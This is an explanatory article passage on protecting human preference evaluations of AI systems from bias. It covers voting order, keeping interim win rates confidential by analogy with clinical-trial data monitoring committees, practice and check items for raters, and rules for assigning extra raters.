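The procedure is better at finding the right winner than at measuring the size of the majority. If the chair calls for B first in the same example, B wins by 4 to 1, because the voter at 0.48 no longer dares to vote for A. That would be a serious flaw in an AI evaluation, where the win rate is usually the result that matters. The option called first also has an advantage, since it can't lose if most voters privately prefer it and can win even if they don't. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert suggest choosing the first option or the first voter at random. They have not tested the procedure on people.

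Some prefer a balanced voting order to a secret ballot, partly because secret ballots are slower and make members less accountable. Rating software largely removes both problems, because it can collect votes privately in seconds and record who cast each one. A balanced order also needs everyone to be present for every item. It might suit a live expert panel that insists on voting aloud, but for most raters a private vote is easier and protects the win rate as well.

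### Who may see the count?

Somebody usually has to watch the results before an evaluation ends. Without monitoring, Microsoft's researchers would have missed the sudden drop in Bing's quality score. Medical researchers also need to monitor interim results, but they restrict who sees them.

ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics that the FDA also publishes as guidance, calls for interim analysis to be "a completely confidential process". The doctors running a trial learn only whether it will continue, stop or change. If they knew which treatment was ahead, they might recruit different patients or judge the results differently. In large trials, an independent monitoring committee often reviews the interim comparisons and advises the company.

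FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) classifies results split into "A versus B" as unblinded even if nobody knows which treatment is A. Under the same rule, an evaluator could not show raters "System A has won 62%", even with the systems' names hidden. A trial's data monitoring committee often receives a report in two parts. The open part covers matters such as recruitment and missing data, and the company sponsoring the trial can pass it on. The closed part compares the treatments, and only the committee and its statistician see it.

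According to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, the FDA's 2024 guidance is still a draft and has not replaced the 2006 version. The FDA bases its recommendation to restrict access to interim results mainly on the risk of bias, not on measurements of how much bias a leak would cause.

One analyst who doesn't rate outputs or supervise raters can monitor the interim results. An AI evaluation seldom needs a committee for this because, unlike a clinical trial, it has no patients whose safety might require stopping early.

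| Person | What they can see while voting continues |
|---|---|
| Rater | Number of items completed and results on practice items |
| Team leader | Completion rates, missing answers, time per item and raters' results on check items |
| Separate analyst | Votes for each item and each system |

SPIRIT, a guideline for writing trial protocols, recommends stating in advance who will see outcome data while a trial is running. An evaluator could do the same with one sentence in the evaluation plan. The plan should also state when the analyst will look at the data and what result would justify stopping. If two systems are equally good, testing for a difference at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

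Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), in *Data Monitoring Committees*, note that keeping interim results confidential is still controversial in some cases, such as when the data could already support a drug's approval. A company that wants to release a model before its evaluation ends faces a similar problem. The analyst can share the interim results with the person who decides on the release, but if that person talks to the raters every day, the raters may soon learn them too.

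### Feedback without live results

Raters need feedback to learn the guidelines, and supervisors need to know which raters are careless. Practice items can serve both purposes if the evaluator keeps them separate from the scored items. After rating a practice item, a rater sees the correct answer and the reason for it, which reveals nothing about the interim results for the scored items.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators attended training sessions on the software and the definitions they would use before starting a main set of about 175 texts, which took two weeks.

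Practice items can also teach raters the trainer's taste, and Sherif's experiments suggest that people keep a group's norm after leaving it. Teaching raters which of two poems is better, for example, would influence them much as showing them a tally of interim results does. If the aim is to learn what people prefer, practice should cover only the rules, the scale and errors that anyone can verify.

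For quality control, the evaluator can mix unmarked check items with known answers into the live ones. Supervisors can then judge raters on these items rather than on agreement with the majority, so raters have less reason to guess what others will say. However, experts must first settle the answers to the check items, and raters must spend time on them.

An evaluator can measure how stable results are even for questions of taste, which have no correct answers to check against. *SpeechCritic* (2026) collected three annotations for most speech comparisons, and 20 for each of 30 shared comparisons to test whether the majority of three raters matches that of a larger panel. Majorities from small panels are unreliable when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of people prefer A, a majority of three independent raters will choose A only 57% of the time. A shared set like this could also help detect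 whether seeing interim results influences raters. The evaluator could collect the set's votes only from raters who have never seen a tally, then compare them with other raters' votes on the same items.

Evaluators also use interim votes to decide which items need more raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* suggests using AI ratings to decide this before any person has voted. Its policy assigns three raters when the AI ratings of the options are close and two when they are far apart, which saves about a third of the annotation cost on the prompts with two raters. If an evaluator uses human votes to pick disputed items, the software should mix those items with ordinary ones. Otherwise the extra raters will know that earlier raters disagreed, even without seeing a vote count.
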